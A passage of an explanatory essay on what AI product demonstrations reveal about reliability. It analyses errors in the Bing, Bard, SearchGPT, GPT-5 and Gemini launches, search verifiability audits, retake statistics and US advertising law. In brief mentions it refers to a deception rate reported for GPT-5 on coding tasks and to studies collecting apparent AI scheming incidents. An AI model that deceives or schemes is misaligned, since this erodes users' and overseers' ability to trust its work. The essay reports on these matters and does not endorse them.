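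| Lululemon: operating margin | 20.7% | 19.0% |
| Lululemon: earnings per share | $1.65 | $2.00 |

The opening sentence of Bing's summary was correct and nearly identical to Gap's own wording, so the system evidently had the right document, and better retrieval would not have prevented its errors. It mislabeled the gross margin figure, a real number from the document, and gave two figures, 5.9% and $0.42, that appear nowhere in the document.

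Bing also gave forecasts for Gap's full-year operating margin and earnings per share that aren't in the announcement. Brereton acknowledges that the forecasts may have come from another document. In the comparison, Bing gave the right cash and inventory figures for Lululemon but the wrong ones for Gap.

Bing's figure for Gap's adjusted operating margin was about 50% too high, and its figure for Gap's adjusted earnings per share was about 40% too low, so no investor could use them. Someone who read only the comparison would still have correctly concluded that Lululemon was far more profitable.

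The other errors are harder to classify. When Mehdi asked for the pros and cons of the best-selling pet vacuums, Bing said that a handheld Bissell model had weak suction, a short 16-foot cord and enough noise to scare pets. The article it cited mentioned none of these drawbacks and described a cordless vacuum, so the claims were unsupported and the one about the cord was false for that vacuum. However, a corded version with the same name exists, and it may well be noisy.

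For nightlife in Mexico City, Bing recommended El Almacen without mentioning that it is one of the city's oldest gay bars. The omission would be harmful to visitors who would choose differently if they knew. Bing also described Primer Nivel, a nightclub, as popular with young people, but the latest reviews Brereton could find were from 2014 and 2016. The lack of recent reviews suggests the club may have closed or become less popular, but it is weak evidence that the claim was false.

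Microsoft said it had analyzed the findings and expected the system to make mistakes during the preview period, and that user feedback would help improve it. Before anybody found the errors, Mehdi had warned that "we'll make our share of mistakes", according to Kelly's CNN article *Microsoft’s Bing AI demo called out for several errors*. Microsoft's shares were essentially flat the day after Brereton's post, although its demonstration had included a whole table of wrong figures. The demonstration with a single false sentence had coincided with a loss of $100 billion, so the stock market's reaction was a poor measure of how bad a demonstration was.

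People noticed the exoplanet error faster than the Gap error because many astronomers know who first photographed an exoplanet, and some were there when it happened. Nobody in the audience was likely to know Gap's adjusted operating margin by heart, and 5.9% is an ordinary figure for a clothing company, so somebody had to open the document to find the error.

A checker who opens the source document can still misread it. Brereton wrongly corrected Bing's figure for the merchandise margin because he mistook the unadjusted drop of 4.8 points for the adjusted one. *Google wasn't the only one to make errors in its A.I. demo* (Gordon, 2023), a Fortune article, gives Lululemon's operating margin as 19.4%, which is the adjusted figure for the same quarter a year earlier. It also says Bard claimed that Webb was the first telescope to discover an exoplanet, when Bard's claim was about photographing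 one. Most of Brereton's corrections stand, and Bing did invent figures, but these mistakes are a reason to check corrections against the original documents before counting a demonstration's errors.

### Three later errors in AI answers

At its I/O conference in May 2024, Google showed a video of a photographer pointing a phone at a film camera and asking why the lever wasn't moving all the way. The answer was a list of suggestions, and the video highlighted the suggestion to open the back of the camera and gently remove the film. The Verge's *Google's Gemini video search makes factual error in demo* (2024) pointed out that this ruins the pictures already taken unless it is done in complete darkness.

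PetaPixel's *Google’s New Gemini AI Confidently Gives Wrong Camera Advice* (2024) offers a more likely diagnosis, that the roll was finished. The lever pulls the film forward after each shot, so it stops at the end of the roll. The photographer probably just needed to rewind the film, and Gemini's suggestions included pressing the rewind button.

"Remove the film" is advice, so it can't be false in the way that a date can. It is harmful because it doesn't say to do this in the dark, which would have saved the photographs. A grader who split the answer into factual claims, as Xu and colleagues did with AI Overviews, would have left this sentence out.

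In July 2024, OpenAI announced SearchGPT, a prototype of the search feature it planned to add to ChatGPT. In a prerecorded video, a user searched for music festivals in Boone, North Carolina, in August. The first result was An Appalachian Summer Festival, with dates of July 29 to August 16. The festival had started on June 29 and was to hold its last concert on July 27. The Atlantic's *OopsGPT* (2024) reports that the dates in the video were when the festival's box office would be closed, which the box office confirmed to the magazine.

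The festival should not have been on a list for August. Another festival on the list was in Asheville, about two hours' drive away, although the rest of the answer seemed correct. As with the Gap figures, the system seems to have found real information and misapplied it. An OpenAI spokesperson responded that SearchGPT was "an initial prototype" and that the company would keep improving it.

The third error was in physics. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, a presenter asked it to explain the Bernoulli effect, the link between a fluid's speed and its pressure, and why airplanes have the shape they do. Its explanation assumed that air passing over the curved top of a wing must move faster because it has farther to travel in the same time. Viewers recognized this as a well-known mistake. The air above and below the wing doesn't have to reach the back at the same time, and the air above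 normally gets there first.

The false explanation has appeared in many textbooks, so a model can learn it as a common and apparently well-supported fact, whereas a model that gives a birthday its training text never mentions is guessing. Kalai and his co-authors' theory doesn't cover errors learned from textbooks, because it assumes training text without errors.

### Errors by the presenters

The GPT-5 launch also included faulty charts. In one, which compared scores on a coding benchmark, the bar for GPT-5's 52.8% was taller than the bar for o3's 69.1%. The bars for o3 and GPT-4o were the same height, although GPT-4o scored 30.8%. Another chart showed a deception rate of 50% for GPT-5 on coding tasks, but the rate in OpenAI's written announcement was 16.5%. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it "a mega chart screwup" and noted that the charts on the company's blog were correct.

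There is no evidence that GPT-5 made these charts, and mistakes on slides have little to do with how accurately a model answers questions. The second chart made GPT-5 look much worse than it was. Counting the charts alongside the physics explanation would mix the company's mistakes with the model's.

It's much less clear who was responsible for Google's false statistic about Gouda. For the Super Bowl in February 2025, Google made 50 ads about small businesses that use its AI, one for each US state. In the Wisconsin ad, the owner of a cheese shop asks Gemini for help with a product description. The resulting description includes the false claim that Gouda accounts for "50 to 60 percent of the world's cheese consumption."

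Nate Hake, a travel blogger, pointed out that a Super Bowl ad for Google's Gemini was wrong to claim that Gouda makes up more than half of the cheese eaten worldwide. *A Super Bowl ad featuring Google's Gemini AI contained a whopper* (Ivanova, 2025) quotes Andrew Novakovic, an agricultural economist at Cornell University, who thinks Gouda is probably the most common single variety in world trade but almost certainly not the most widely eaten. In the United States it isn't among the ten most popular cheeses. Nobody has good worldwide figures, but a share above half is implausible.

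Jerry Dischler, a Google executive, replied to Hake that the figure was "not a hallucination", because several websites gave it. Google then removed the figure from the advertisement before the game. A spokesperson told Ivanova that the shop's owner had suggested having Gemini rewrite the description without the figure, and repeated that the AI had drawn on a website that was wrong. The owner, Ken McNulty, gave a similar account in WPR's *Wisconsin Cheese Mart featured in national Super Bowl ad*.

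Google was right that the claim was not a hallucination in the narrow sense, but it was still false, and it would have misinformed a customer who read it on the shop's website just as much as a hallucination would.

According to Thurrott, a technology news site, The Verge then found the same description, with the same statistic, on an archived copy of the shop's website from August 2020. Neither Gemini nor Bard existed in 2020. Gizmodo's *Google’s AI Super Bowl Ad Fiasco Somehow Gets Worse* concludes that Gemini didn't write the text. Futurism, another news site, also considers the possibility that Google had prompted Gemini until it reproduced the old description word for word.

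The case is weak evidence about how often Gemini makes things up. If Google's staff pasted the old text into the video, the false statistic was a human error, and the advertisement misrepresented what Gemini had done. If Gemini copied the text from the shop's own page, it accurately reproduced a false claim from its source.

The presenters are also partly responsible for the error in the film-camera video. The Verge says Google highlighted the worst suggestion, while PetaPixel says the AI assistant did. Either way, the company's staff reviewed the video, or should have, and published it. People also failed to catch the false text that the AI wrote in the Bard, Bing and SearchGPT demonstrations. Microsoft recorded its searches a day before showing them, and checking the Gap figures takes a few minutes.

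Staff can also mislead through editing alone. Fortune's *Google VP Sissie Hsiao* (2023) reports that Google acknowledged it "did shorten parts" of a Gemini video in December 2023. The editing concerns how the company presented the system rather than any false statement in its answers.

### Bing's demonstration and the released product

Microsoft opened a preview of the new Bing to users soon after the demonstration, and it made similar errors. CNN tried two queries like Mehdi's within about a week. When asked for Meta's fourth-quarter results, Bing referred to the press release but gave revenue of $34.12 billion instead of $32.17 billion, and wrote that revenue had risen when it had fallen. When asked about baby cribs, it listed a water-resistant mattress pad that the cited article didn't mention. These errors closely match the Gap and vacuum errors, but Kelly doesn't give the total number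 of queries CNN tried, so the results don't show how often such errors occurred.

For a rate, the best source from the time is Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*. They sent 1,450 queries to Bing Chat, as the chat feature was called, and to three rivals between late February and late March 2023. The queries included real Google searches, questions from a Reddit forum, debate topics and essay questions from an Oxford entrance exam. One of 34 paid annotators first rated how useful each answer seemed, then judged whether the linked pages fully supported each sentence, and finally whether each link supported the sentence it was attached to:

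| | Sentences fully supported | Links that support their sentence | Usefulness, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.48 |
| Perplexity | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.56 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.62 |
| Average | 51.5% | 74.5% | 4.50 |

The 51.5% average in the paper's summary is often the only number people quote. YouChat, whose answers frequently had no links, lowers it considerably. The average for the other three is 65%.

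Annotators found YouChat's answers the most useful and Bing's the least, the reverse of their ranking for how reliably their links worked. Four products are too few to establish a general rule, but the ratings show that an answer can seem helpful to someone who hasn't checked its sources. That may be why a room full of reporters did not question the Gap summary.

Liu and colleagues also found that Bing copied more closely from its sources than the other products did, and they think this explains why its links were so reliable. The Gap summary fits that pattern, since its only fully correct sentence was the one that nearly copied the announcement.

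Their rule allows a rough direct comparison. Brereton quotes four statements from Bing's Gap summary. If Gap's announcement counts as the source, it fully supports only the first, or 25%, compared with 58.7% for Bing Chat in the audit. But four statements are a very small sample. If each sentence independently had a 58.7% chance of full support, about 19% of four-sentence answers would have at most one supported sentence. Errors probably cluster within answers, which would make such results more common. The Gap summary was therefore worse than Bing's typical answer, but not extremely unusual.

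The whole demonstration was probably more accurate than the Gap summary. Brereton didn't criticize the first three answers, which covered Mexican painters, Super Bowl parties and whether a love seat would fit in a Honda. But he doesn't appear to have checked every claim in them, so the demonstration has no overall rate to compare with the audit's.

The comparison is also between different kinds of error. People noticed claims in the demonstration that contradicted the facts, whereas a sentence failed the audit if its links didn't fully support it, even if it was as obviously true as that the Pope is Catholic. Liu and colleagues stress that they measured whether readers could verify the answers, not whether the answers were true. The audit therefore doesn't show that 41% of Bing's sentences were false. It supports only the weaker conclusion that the released product's answers often included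 statements its sources didn't back, so the unsupported claims in the demonstration were typical of it.

The audit also used different queries, and none of its query types was a request to summarize a financial report. Microsoft was also changing the product, and said within a week of launch that user feedback had already led to many improvements. All four audited products are now long out of date.

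One example in the paper more closely matches a launch error, though the error is Bard's rather than Bing's. Someone asked one of the four products (the paper doesn't identify it) about the Webb telescope's latest discoveries. It answered that the telescope had "captured the first direct image of an exoplanet" and linked to a NASA page about a different result, Webb's first confirmation that an exoplanet exists. This was at least two weeks after Bard's mistake had made headlines around the world. Two companies' systems had presented a first for Webb as a first for astronomy, which suggests that the cause was more likely the wording of the announcements than a peculiarity of Bard.

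None of the audits described so far took its questions from a launch demonstration. To compare accuracy in demonstrations with accuracy in ordinary use reliably, researchers would have to run a demonstration's own prompts on the released product several times, add a random sample of users' prompts, and have the same people grade all the answers by the same rule. They would also need to do this for many launches, including those in which nobody reported an error.

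## What a demonstration can show about reliability

Until somebody runs that comparison, the case for distrusting demonstrations is based on how companies make them. A company picks the prompts, and it can try each one several times and keep the best output, edit the footage, or show a system that differs from the one it later releases. These choices tend to make a product look more reliable than it is. A demonstration also contains only a few answers, but a small sample can mislead in either direction.

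Google's video "Hands-on with Gemini" is a good test of the argument because on December 6, 2023, Google released both the video and an account of how it was made. The video appears to show a person talking to Gemini and holding up objects while Gemini watches and replies in real time. According to the BBC's *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better*, Gemini was responding to still images and typed prompts from Google's staff, not to voice or video.

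### Choosing the prompts

Google's account, *How it's Made* (Chen, 2023), begins with three photos of a hand. Gemini correctly described the open hand, but interpreted two extended fingers as the number two and a fist as a person knocking on a wooden door. Chen then showed Gemini all three photos together and asked what was going on, adding "Hint: it's a game." Gemini answered that it was rock, paper, scissors.

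Gemini needed more help with a game in which it had to follow a ball under three cups. Google's staff numbered the positions, told Gemini where the ball was and worked through two swaps as examples before asking about a third. Developers normally give a model examples to get better results. But viewers who expected Gemini to follow the cups just by watching were imagining a harder task than the one it did.

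The choice of questions can change an error rate a great deal, as it did in the EBU's study. Wording matters too. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure its effect on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks. Testers repeat each task with the instruction reworded, for example "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription", and divide the new success rate by the old one. A system that succeeds 80% of the time with the original wording and 60% with the new one scores 0.75. A demonstration normally uses one wording, so viewers can't see whether the system would do worse with another.

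In June 2024 Apple presented a video of a new Siri that could use personal data, for instance to find out when the user's mother's flight would land. It later delayed the features. In 2025 Craig Federighi, Apple's software chief, insisted that the video had shown "real working software", but said that it wasn't reliable enough "as you got off the beaten path", according to 9to5Mac's *Apple categorically denies Siri vaporware claims, and offers a better explanation*. If that is right, the demonstration was genuine, but the choice of prompts made it a poor guide to how Siri would handle people's own questions.

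### Keeping the best output

Chen acknowledges in the post that Gemini "won't always get this challenge right" in the cup game, and that swapping two empty cups sometimes confused it. Google's staff had therefore seen it fail, but Chen doesn't say how many times. Assembly Magazine, a manufacturing trade publication, described the video as successful responses edited together.

Even a poor system soon produces a clean take. If it errs on a share e of its tries, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one clean take in k tries is

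1 − e^k

For a system that errs 40% of the time, five takes give 1 − 0.4^5, or 99%.

| Error rate | One take | Three takes | Five takes | Ten takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60% | 94% | 99% | 99.99% |
| 70% | 30% | 66% | 83% | 97% |
| 90% | 10% | 27% | 41% | 65% |

Retakes matter even more when a video has several scenes. A system that errs 40% of the time has less than a 5% chance of getting six scenes right on the first try. If each scene can have up to five takes, the chance of getting a correct take of all six is 94%.

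Tries aren't always independent, though. Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency by running each task several times and calculating (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. A system that fails 40% of the time on every task scores 0.04. A system that always fails on 40% of tasks and always succeeds on the rest scores 1, even though both systems have the same overall error rate. Rerunning a failed prompt doesn't help the second system, but if its staff try five different prompts at random, there is again a 99% chance that at least one will work.

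In March 2025, Robby Walker, a senior director at Apple, told the Siri team that delayed Siri features worked properly only two-thirds to 80% of the time. The Edge Malaysia's *Apple’s Siri chief calls AI delays ugly and embarrassing, promises fixes* (2025), a republished Bloomberg article, adds that Walker showed successful examples at the same meeting, in which Siri found his driver's license number, located photos of a child, and added content and recipients to an email.

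If each task had a success rate between two-thirds and 80%, all three tasks would work on the first try 30% to 51% of the time. With up to three takes of each, the chance rises to between 89% and 98%. The examples were therefore compatible with the failure rate that had led Apple to delay the features. 9to5Mac asked how many takes Apple had needed for its public videos, but Apple hasn't published the answer.

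### Edited footage

Google disclosed in a footnote to the Gemini video that it had reduced the delays and shortened the outputs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google admits the Gemini AI demo hands-on video was staged*. The footnote did not mention that the spoken conversation never took place.

The difference between the video and Gemini's actual input matters more in some scenes than in others. In one scene, a person squeezes a rubber duck and remarks on the squeak, and Gemini works out what the duck is made of. The actual input was a still image of the duck and a typed message that it squeaked. The difference here is modest, since both versions describe the squeak in words.

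The scene with a world map is much more misleading. When asked for a game, Gemini appears to invent one in which the player guesses a country from clues. But Google's staff had given Gemini the idea and the rules, along with examples of a right and a wrong guess. Gemini wrote the clues and recognized from still images which country the player was pointing at, which was still impressive, as the BBC acknowledged.

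Fortune (2023) reported that Sissie Hsiao, a Google vice president, called the video "completely real" and said that all its prompts and responses were real. This is a reasonable defense of the duck scene, but it is hard to reconcile with the map scene, in which viewers hear a different request from the one Gemini received.

### A system other than the released one

Bloomberg reported that Apple's 2024 video was a mock-up and that Apple had only a barely working prototype, but Federighi maintained that Apple had filmed working software. Either way, customers were going to get a different system. Mike Rockwell, who took over Siri, said in June 2026 that Apple had rebuilt it "from the ground up" (Christoffel, 2026, *Apple explains why Siri's major iOS 27 overhaul took so long*). The new version uses Google's Gemini models. Even a precise error rate for the 2024 software would therefore be of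 little use to someone using the new Siri.

A special setup can also make a demonstration less reliable. At Meta's Connect event in September 2025, a chef asked the AI assistant in Meta's smart glasses what to do first to make a steak sauce. The assistant kept answering that he had already combined the base ingredients. Lutz (2025) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg blames bad Wi-Fi after the live demo* that Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, blamed the Wi-Fi.

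Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, later gave a different explanation, according to UploadVR's *Meta Explains Why Its Connect Live Demos Failed On-Stage* (2025). Meta had moved the assistant's traffic to a development server to protect the demonstration. The chef's command, heard over the loudspeakers, started the assistant on every pair of the glasses in the building, which overloaded the server. Ordinary users would not have been on that server, so the failure is weak evidence about the product they could buy.

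### What a few clean answers can establish

Suppose a company avoided all these problems. It drew prompts at random from real use, tried each once on the released product, and showed every answer, and all the answers were right. The highest error rate p that is still compatible with n clean answers at 95% confidence is the solution of

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

At that error rate, a run of n clean answers would happen only one time in 20. In *Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet*, Cook (2010) derives a shortcut from this equation, the "rule of three", which puts the limit at about 3/n.

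| Clean answers | Highest error rate still compatible |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule of three to surgeons who read reports of operations without complications. They state it for more than 30 cases. For five cases, it gives an upper limit of 60%, well above the exact limit.

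The 45% is only an upper limit on the error rate. A system with a 5% error rate gives five error-free answers in a row 77% of the time, and one with a 10% error rate does so 59% of the time. Five error-free answers should therefore hardly change the mind of a viewer who already expected an error rate in that range.

In Meta's other failure at Connect, Zuckerberg couldn't answer a video call on the new glasses. Bosworth said that Meta had tested video calls "a hundred times" without seeing the bug, which appeared because the display went to sleep just as the call arrived. Even if the tests resembled real use, a hundred clean ones would leave a failure rate of up to 3% possible. If the display rarely went to sleep during the tests, they could have missed a fault that users would encounter more often.

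### What an error in a demonstration shows

One error can't establish an error rate either. One of Bard's three answers about the Webb telescope was false. If the three answers had been a random sample of Bard's answers, the 95% confidence interval for its error rate would have been about 1% to 91%.

They weren't a random sample, because Google could check them before publishing. Suppose that a share e of a system's answers is wrong, and that staff catch a share c of the errors and try again until an answer passes. The share of published answers that are wrong is then

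e(1 − c) / (1 − ec)

If the system errs 40% of the time and the staff catch 90% of the errors, about 6% of the published answers will be wrong. A system that errs 6% of the time would produce the same share of wrong answers with no checking. A viewer who sees an error can't tell which case is closer to the truth.

The error does show that the company's checking failed, or that it didn't check. Gordon reports that Google employees complained the company had rushed the announcement to get ahead of Microsoft. John Hennessy, Alphabet's chairman, said that mistakes like Bard's were the reason Google had hesitated to announce a competitor to ChatGPT. Both remarks suggest that Google knew the risk and accepted it under pressure from a rival. The bad film-camera advice in Google's 2024 video is further evidence of poor checking, since the staff had time to ask someone who uses film.

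### The case for demonstrations

Demonstrations are usually meant to show that something is possible, and one genuine success is enough for that. Much of this criticism judges them against a purpose they don't have. A Google spokesperson told the BBC that the company made the Gemini video "to showcase the range of Gemini's capabilities and to inspire developers." A developer considering a geography game first needs to know whether Gemini can tell Australia from Brazil on a map at all. The developer can test how often it succeeds later, starting with the prompts in Google's post.

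A careful demonstration can also correct underestimates of what a system can do. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that evaluate AI, warns that readers can take a poor result from one configuration as proof that "AI can't do X". If each of nine features of a test setup preserves 95% of a system's ability, and these effects multiply, the system keeps only 63% of its ability. At 90% each, it keeps 39%. A company that demonstrates its best model with carefully written prompts avoids much of this loss.

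A demonstration shows that a system can do something, as long as the system really did what the viewer sees it do. The map scene doesn't meet this condition, because it appears to show Gemini inventing a game that Google's staff had described to it. The cup game is better evidence, but only for viewers who know that Gemini was given still images and worked examples.

Live sessions partly solve the problem of selection. At a Google event in August 2024, Gemini failed twice before succeeding on the third try, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google's AI Model Gemini Stumbles Twice During Live Demo; Netizens React*. The audience learned that the feature could fail, which an edited video could have hidden by showing only the third try. The session gives only a very imprecise estimate of how often it fails. If the tries were independent and the presenter would have continued until one worked,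 the result is compatible with a failure rate anywhere from 16% to 99%.

Even so, the company chooses the prompts for a live session and can rehearse them. A live session can also make a product look worse than it is. Engadget's *Meta CTO explains the cause of its embarrassing smart glasses demo failures* (2025) reports that Bosworth described Meta's problems as demo failures, not product failures. He pointed out that people don't usually wear the glasses in a room with about 3,000 radios. Zuckerberg failed to answer the call four times, but the same bug blocked every attempt, so the failures count as only one piece of evidence.

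Companies can avoid this kind of embarrassment by recording their presentations in advance. Fox Business' *Zuckerberg's AI glasses live demo fails spectacularly at major tech event* quotes Lance Ulanoff, a technology journalist, as saying that Apple stopped presenting its keynotes live for this reason and now shows videos over which it has "total control". Companies have a good reason to prefer edited videos if audiences punish live failures more than editing.

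Bosworth's better defense was that critics could try the glasses. UploadVR's reporter had used the assistant and found it worked as described, and other outlets had made video calls successfully. By contrast, the Apple commentator John Gruber noted that Apple had not shown journalists the features in its Siri video, even in a demonstration run by its own staff with a prepared script and devices. A reporter's short trial shows that a feature exists outside the company's video, but it doesn't establish an error rate.

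Products also improve after launch. Apple reintroduced the AI-powered Siri in June 2026 (Bonifacic, 2026, *Apple reintroduces the AI-powered Siri it announced at WWDC 2024*). After using the test version for a month, Christoffel (2026) was delighted with it (*iOS 27’s new Siri delivers in every single way I’d hoped for*). The 2024 video was therefore a fair guide to what Apple wanted to build, but a poor guide to when it would work. One satisfied review doesn't show how often the new Siri fails.

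Reliability also doesn't necessarily improve as fast as capability. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released over about two years and found that reliability had improved only slightly while accuracy rose. They tested agents on two benchmarks, and newer models have since come out, so the result may not hold for today's search products. Later improvement doesn't help people deciding at launch whether to trust an answer.

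### Failures that spread online

Failures can be as misleading a sample as successes, because people rarely share routine correct answers, such as how long to boil an egg. In May 2024, people shared AI Overviews that recommended eating rocks and adding "about 1/8 cup of non-toxic glue" to pizza sauce (quoted in Fortune, 2024). Another overview praised running with scissors as exercise. Platformer's *Google’s AI search setback* mentions one that suggested putting gasoline in spaghetti and another that counted only 17 white American presidents.

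This effect can be strong. Suppose that 1% of answers are wrong, and that users are 1,000 times as likely to post a wrong answer as a right one. They would then post about 1,000 wrong answers for every 99 right ones, so 91% of the posted answers would be wrong. Someone who knew the product only from social media would think it was nearly always wrong.

Collections of failures have the same bias. Mousicos's *AI Gone Wrong* (2023), a list of AI errors still being updated in October 2026, openly tracks "the worst offenders". But posted failures can also understate how common failures are. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which collected incidents of apparent AI scheming from posts on X, found that its method favors dramatic behavior and probably misses many cases that users don't recognize or can't share. Collections of AI errors probably also miss many false answers that look plausible, such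 as the wrong year for the Bob Marley Museum.

Google (2024) responded that many of the shared screenshots were fake, including ones about leaving dogs in cars and smoking while pregnant. It added that the genuine errors generally came from uncommon queries. Both points are good reasons not to estimate an error rate from screenshots. But Casey Newton, Platformer's editor, got an overview recommending eating one to three rocks a day, so the best-known errors weren't all fake.

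Google also reported finding a content policy violation on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries with an overview. That count covers harmful, obscene or otherwise prohibited content, not false answers in general. If 9% of overviews were wrong, as Oumi later found on SimpleQA, 7 million queries would produce 630,000 wrong answers. Google said it had tested the feature on samples of typical queries before launch, but it didn't publish the error rate.

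The viral errors showed that a satirical article or a forum joke could get through Google's safeguards. Such examples are useful for finding faults, and Google made more than a dozen technical changes after studying them. But Fortune reported in mid-June that the glue advice was still appearing.

### What would make a demonstration informative

Researchers who study AI behavior face a similar problem with striking examples. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which compares research on AI scheming with earlier attempts to teach apes language, warns that cherry-picked anecdotes can mislead readers about how a model usually behaves. It recommends statistical modeling and praises studies that use control conditions or publish their analysis plans in advance. A product launch doesn't need all of that, but a company could make its demonstrations much more informative with four changes.

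A company demonstrating an AI search product could let outsiders choose the prompts, but reporters might pick trick questions, which would make the product look worse than it is in ordinary use. It would be better for an outside organization to draw a random sample of real queries from the company's records, with private information removed.

A company could also publish every run, including failures and retakes. For the cup game, Google would have reported how many sequences of swaps it tried and how many Gemini followed correctly, so that viewers could tell how typical the best take was.

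The company should test the configuration that customers will get, and say which subscription it requires. If the product isn't finished, the company can say so and repeat the test at release. Apple would have had to repeat the test with Siri, because the system it showed in 2024 and the one it rebuilt for 2026 could have very different error rates.

Finally, the company could state an error rate beside the demonstration, along with the number of trials and what it counted as an error. It would need 59 answers in a row without an error to claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%, and 299 to claim that it is below 1%. It would usually do better to run a fixed number of trials and report the errors. Six wrong answers out of 100 would give a confidence interval of about 2% to 13%. That range is wide, but it is far more useful than five perfect answers, and the company could print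 it in one line under the video.

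## When a showcase counts as misleading advertising

US law bans misleading advertising, though it doesn't generally require a company to print an error rate under its video. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the ban. Under its policy statement (FTC, 1983), an advertisement is deceptive if it contains a claim or omission that is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they choose or do. The agency doesn't have to show that the advertisement misled anyone.

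The FTC considers the impression the whole advertisement makes, including its pictures. If reasonable people could understand it in two ways and one is false, the company is liable for the false one. The company isn't liable for every odd misunderstanding, such as the belief that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. The FTC also generally ignores exaggerations that ordinary people don't take seriously.

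A false statement in an AI answer is not by itself misleading advertising. The statement on Google that Bob Marley's home became a museum in 1987 is false, but it isn't a claim about Google's product. Bard's sentence about the Webb telescope appeared in an advertisement, but the advertising claim was the implication that Bard answers such questions well. An advertisement can also mislead when every answer in it is true, for example if a person rather than the AI wrote the answers. So it matters who wrote the text in Google's Super Bowl advertisement, as well as that its statistic about Gouda was false.

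### The sandpaper test

The main American precedent on staged demonstrations is *Federal Trade Commission v. Colgate-Palmolive Co. et al* (1965), a U.S. Supreme Court case about three television commercials for Rapid Shave shaving cream. To prove how well the cream moisturized, the commercials showed someone spreading it on what looked like sandpaper and then shaving the surface clean with one stroke of a razor. The surface was plexiglass with sand on it. Rapid Shave could soften real sandpaper, but only after about 80 minutes of soaking. Real sandpaper would also have looked like plain colored paper on the televisions of the time.

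The Court accepted the FTC's view that the commercials claimed that Rapid Shave could shave sandpaper, that an experiment had confirmed this, and that viewers were seeing the experiment for themselves. It assumed that the first two claims were true and ruled that the third, which was false, was deceptive by itself. Colgate argued that buyers care only whether a product performs as shown. The Court compared the commercials to a fake testimonial, which is deceptive even if the product is good, because the seller has offered evidence that doesn't exist.

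The ruling doesn't ban props. An advertiser may film happy actors eating mashed potatoes that look like ice cream, because the commercial isn't offering the potatoes as proof of anything. The commercial becomes misleading if it invites viewers to see the ice cream's rich texture for themselves.

Justice Harlan, joined by Justice Stewart, disagreed about the use of props. He argued that the image on the screen is what matters. If viewers could buy the cream and some sandpaper and get the result they saw, he didn't think the plexiglass had deceived them.

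### Edited videos and selected outputs

Google's "Hands-on with Gemini" video is much like the plexiglass. Google invited viewers to watch Gemini perform, but the spoken conversation they saw never took place and was made from still images and typed prompts. Under the Court's reasoning, Google couldn't defend the video just by showing that Gemini could do each task. Harlan's test is more lenient, but the video would pass it only if people could have got the same replies by talking to Gemini in front of a camera, and Google's account of how it made the video doesn't show that they could.

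Google's best defense is that it disclosed the editing, since the Court's ruling covers only undisclosed substitutions. According to *Google Unlists Gemini Video After NAD Inquiry*, an article by the American law firm Kelley Drye, the video opened with the words "Sequences shortened throughout." The note about reduced delays was in the description, below the "more" button, next to a link to the blog post that explained the production. A viewer who didn't open the post would not have learned that Google's staff had typed the prompts.

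The National Advertising Division (NAD), part of the US advertising industry's self-regulatory system, examined whether the video accurately showed how Gemini responded to voice and video, and how fast, but never ruled on the question. According to BBB National Programs' official announcement, *Following National Advertising Division Inquiry, Google Voluntarily Unlists Video Demonstrating Google Gemini* (2024), Google agreed to remove the video from search results and show it only with the blog post. Kelley Drye adds that NAD was not concerned that the video would mislead viewers who saw it with the post.

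A genuine output that a company picked from many attempts is a harder case. The system did produce what viewers see, so there is no equivalent of the plexiglass, but the showcase may falsely imply that the output is typical. The 80 minutes of soaking are a closer comparison. Rapid Shave could shave sandpaper, but not as easily as its commercials suggested. The FTC found that the commercials misrepresented the cream's power, and Colgate didn't contest this finding before the Supreme Court. Similarly, if an AI system usually needs five tries at a task, a video that shows only the successful one makes the task look easier for the system than it is.

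If a system fails only occasionally, a company can fairly argue that everyone expects advertisements to show a product at its best. That argument is poor if the system fails nine times out of ten. Advertising Week's *AI Is Amazing. Your Ads About It Still Have to Be True* advises companies that demonstrations must show what ordinary consumers will experience. Loeb & Loeb's *When AI Marketing Gets Ahead of AI Engineering* (2026), a law firm's review of recent cases, recommends legal review of "curated prompts, cherry-picked outputs, edited response times" before a video appears. This is advice about legal risk, and none of the AI cases discussed here settled how many failures a company may leave out.

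### Apple's "Available Now"

The National Advertising Division (NAD) ruled on some of Apple's advertising, but only on when features would arrive, not how well they worked. *Apple Intelligence* (2025) examined a web page that listed AI features for the iPhone 16 under the words "Available Now". The phone went on sale in September 2024, but Apple didn't release the image tools and the ChatGPT integration until December, or a notification feature until March 31, 2025. The new Siri functions were still missing when NAD closed the case on April 10.

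Apple argued that it had informed customers through press releases, support pages and a footnote leading to small print at the bottom of the page, which said some features would arrive "in the coming months". NAD found these disclosures too hard to notice and too far from the claims. It also found that they contradicted "Available Now", and a disclosure may qualify an advertisement's main message but not contradict it. For the Siri claims, NAD accepted Apple's later solution, which was to state in bold under each one that the feature was still in development. Apple disagreed with the findings about features it had since released, but agreed to follow the recommendations.

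NAD's decision shows that Apple withdrew its Siri video during the inquiry, so NAD never reviewed the video or decided whether it was misleading. This contradicts Loeb & Loeb's account that Apple withdrew it as a result of NAD's recommendations.

Customers also sued. In May 2026 Apple agreed to pay $250 million to settle *Landsheft v. Apple*, without admitting wrongdoing, and a judge gave preliminary approval on July 17, according to Mealey's *Judge Grants Preliminary OK To $250M Settlement For Apple’s Misleading AI Claims* (2026). The settlement covers about 37 million devices. Loeb & Loeb report that a survey for the plaintiffs attributed 5.5% of the price to the advertising of the new Siri, or about $61 on an average price of $1,110. Across all the devices, that is $2.26 billion, roughly nine times the settlement. If the survey is right, people paid more for the promised feature, which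 is good evidence that the claims were material.

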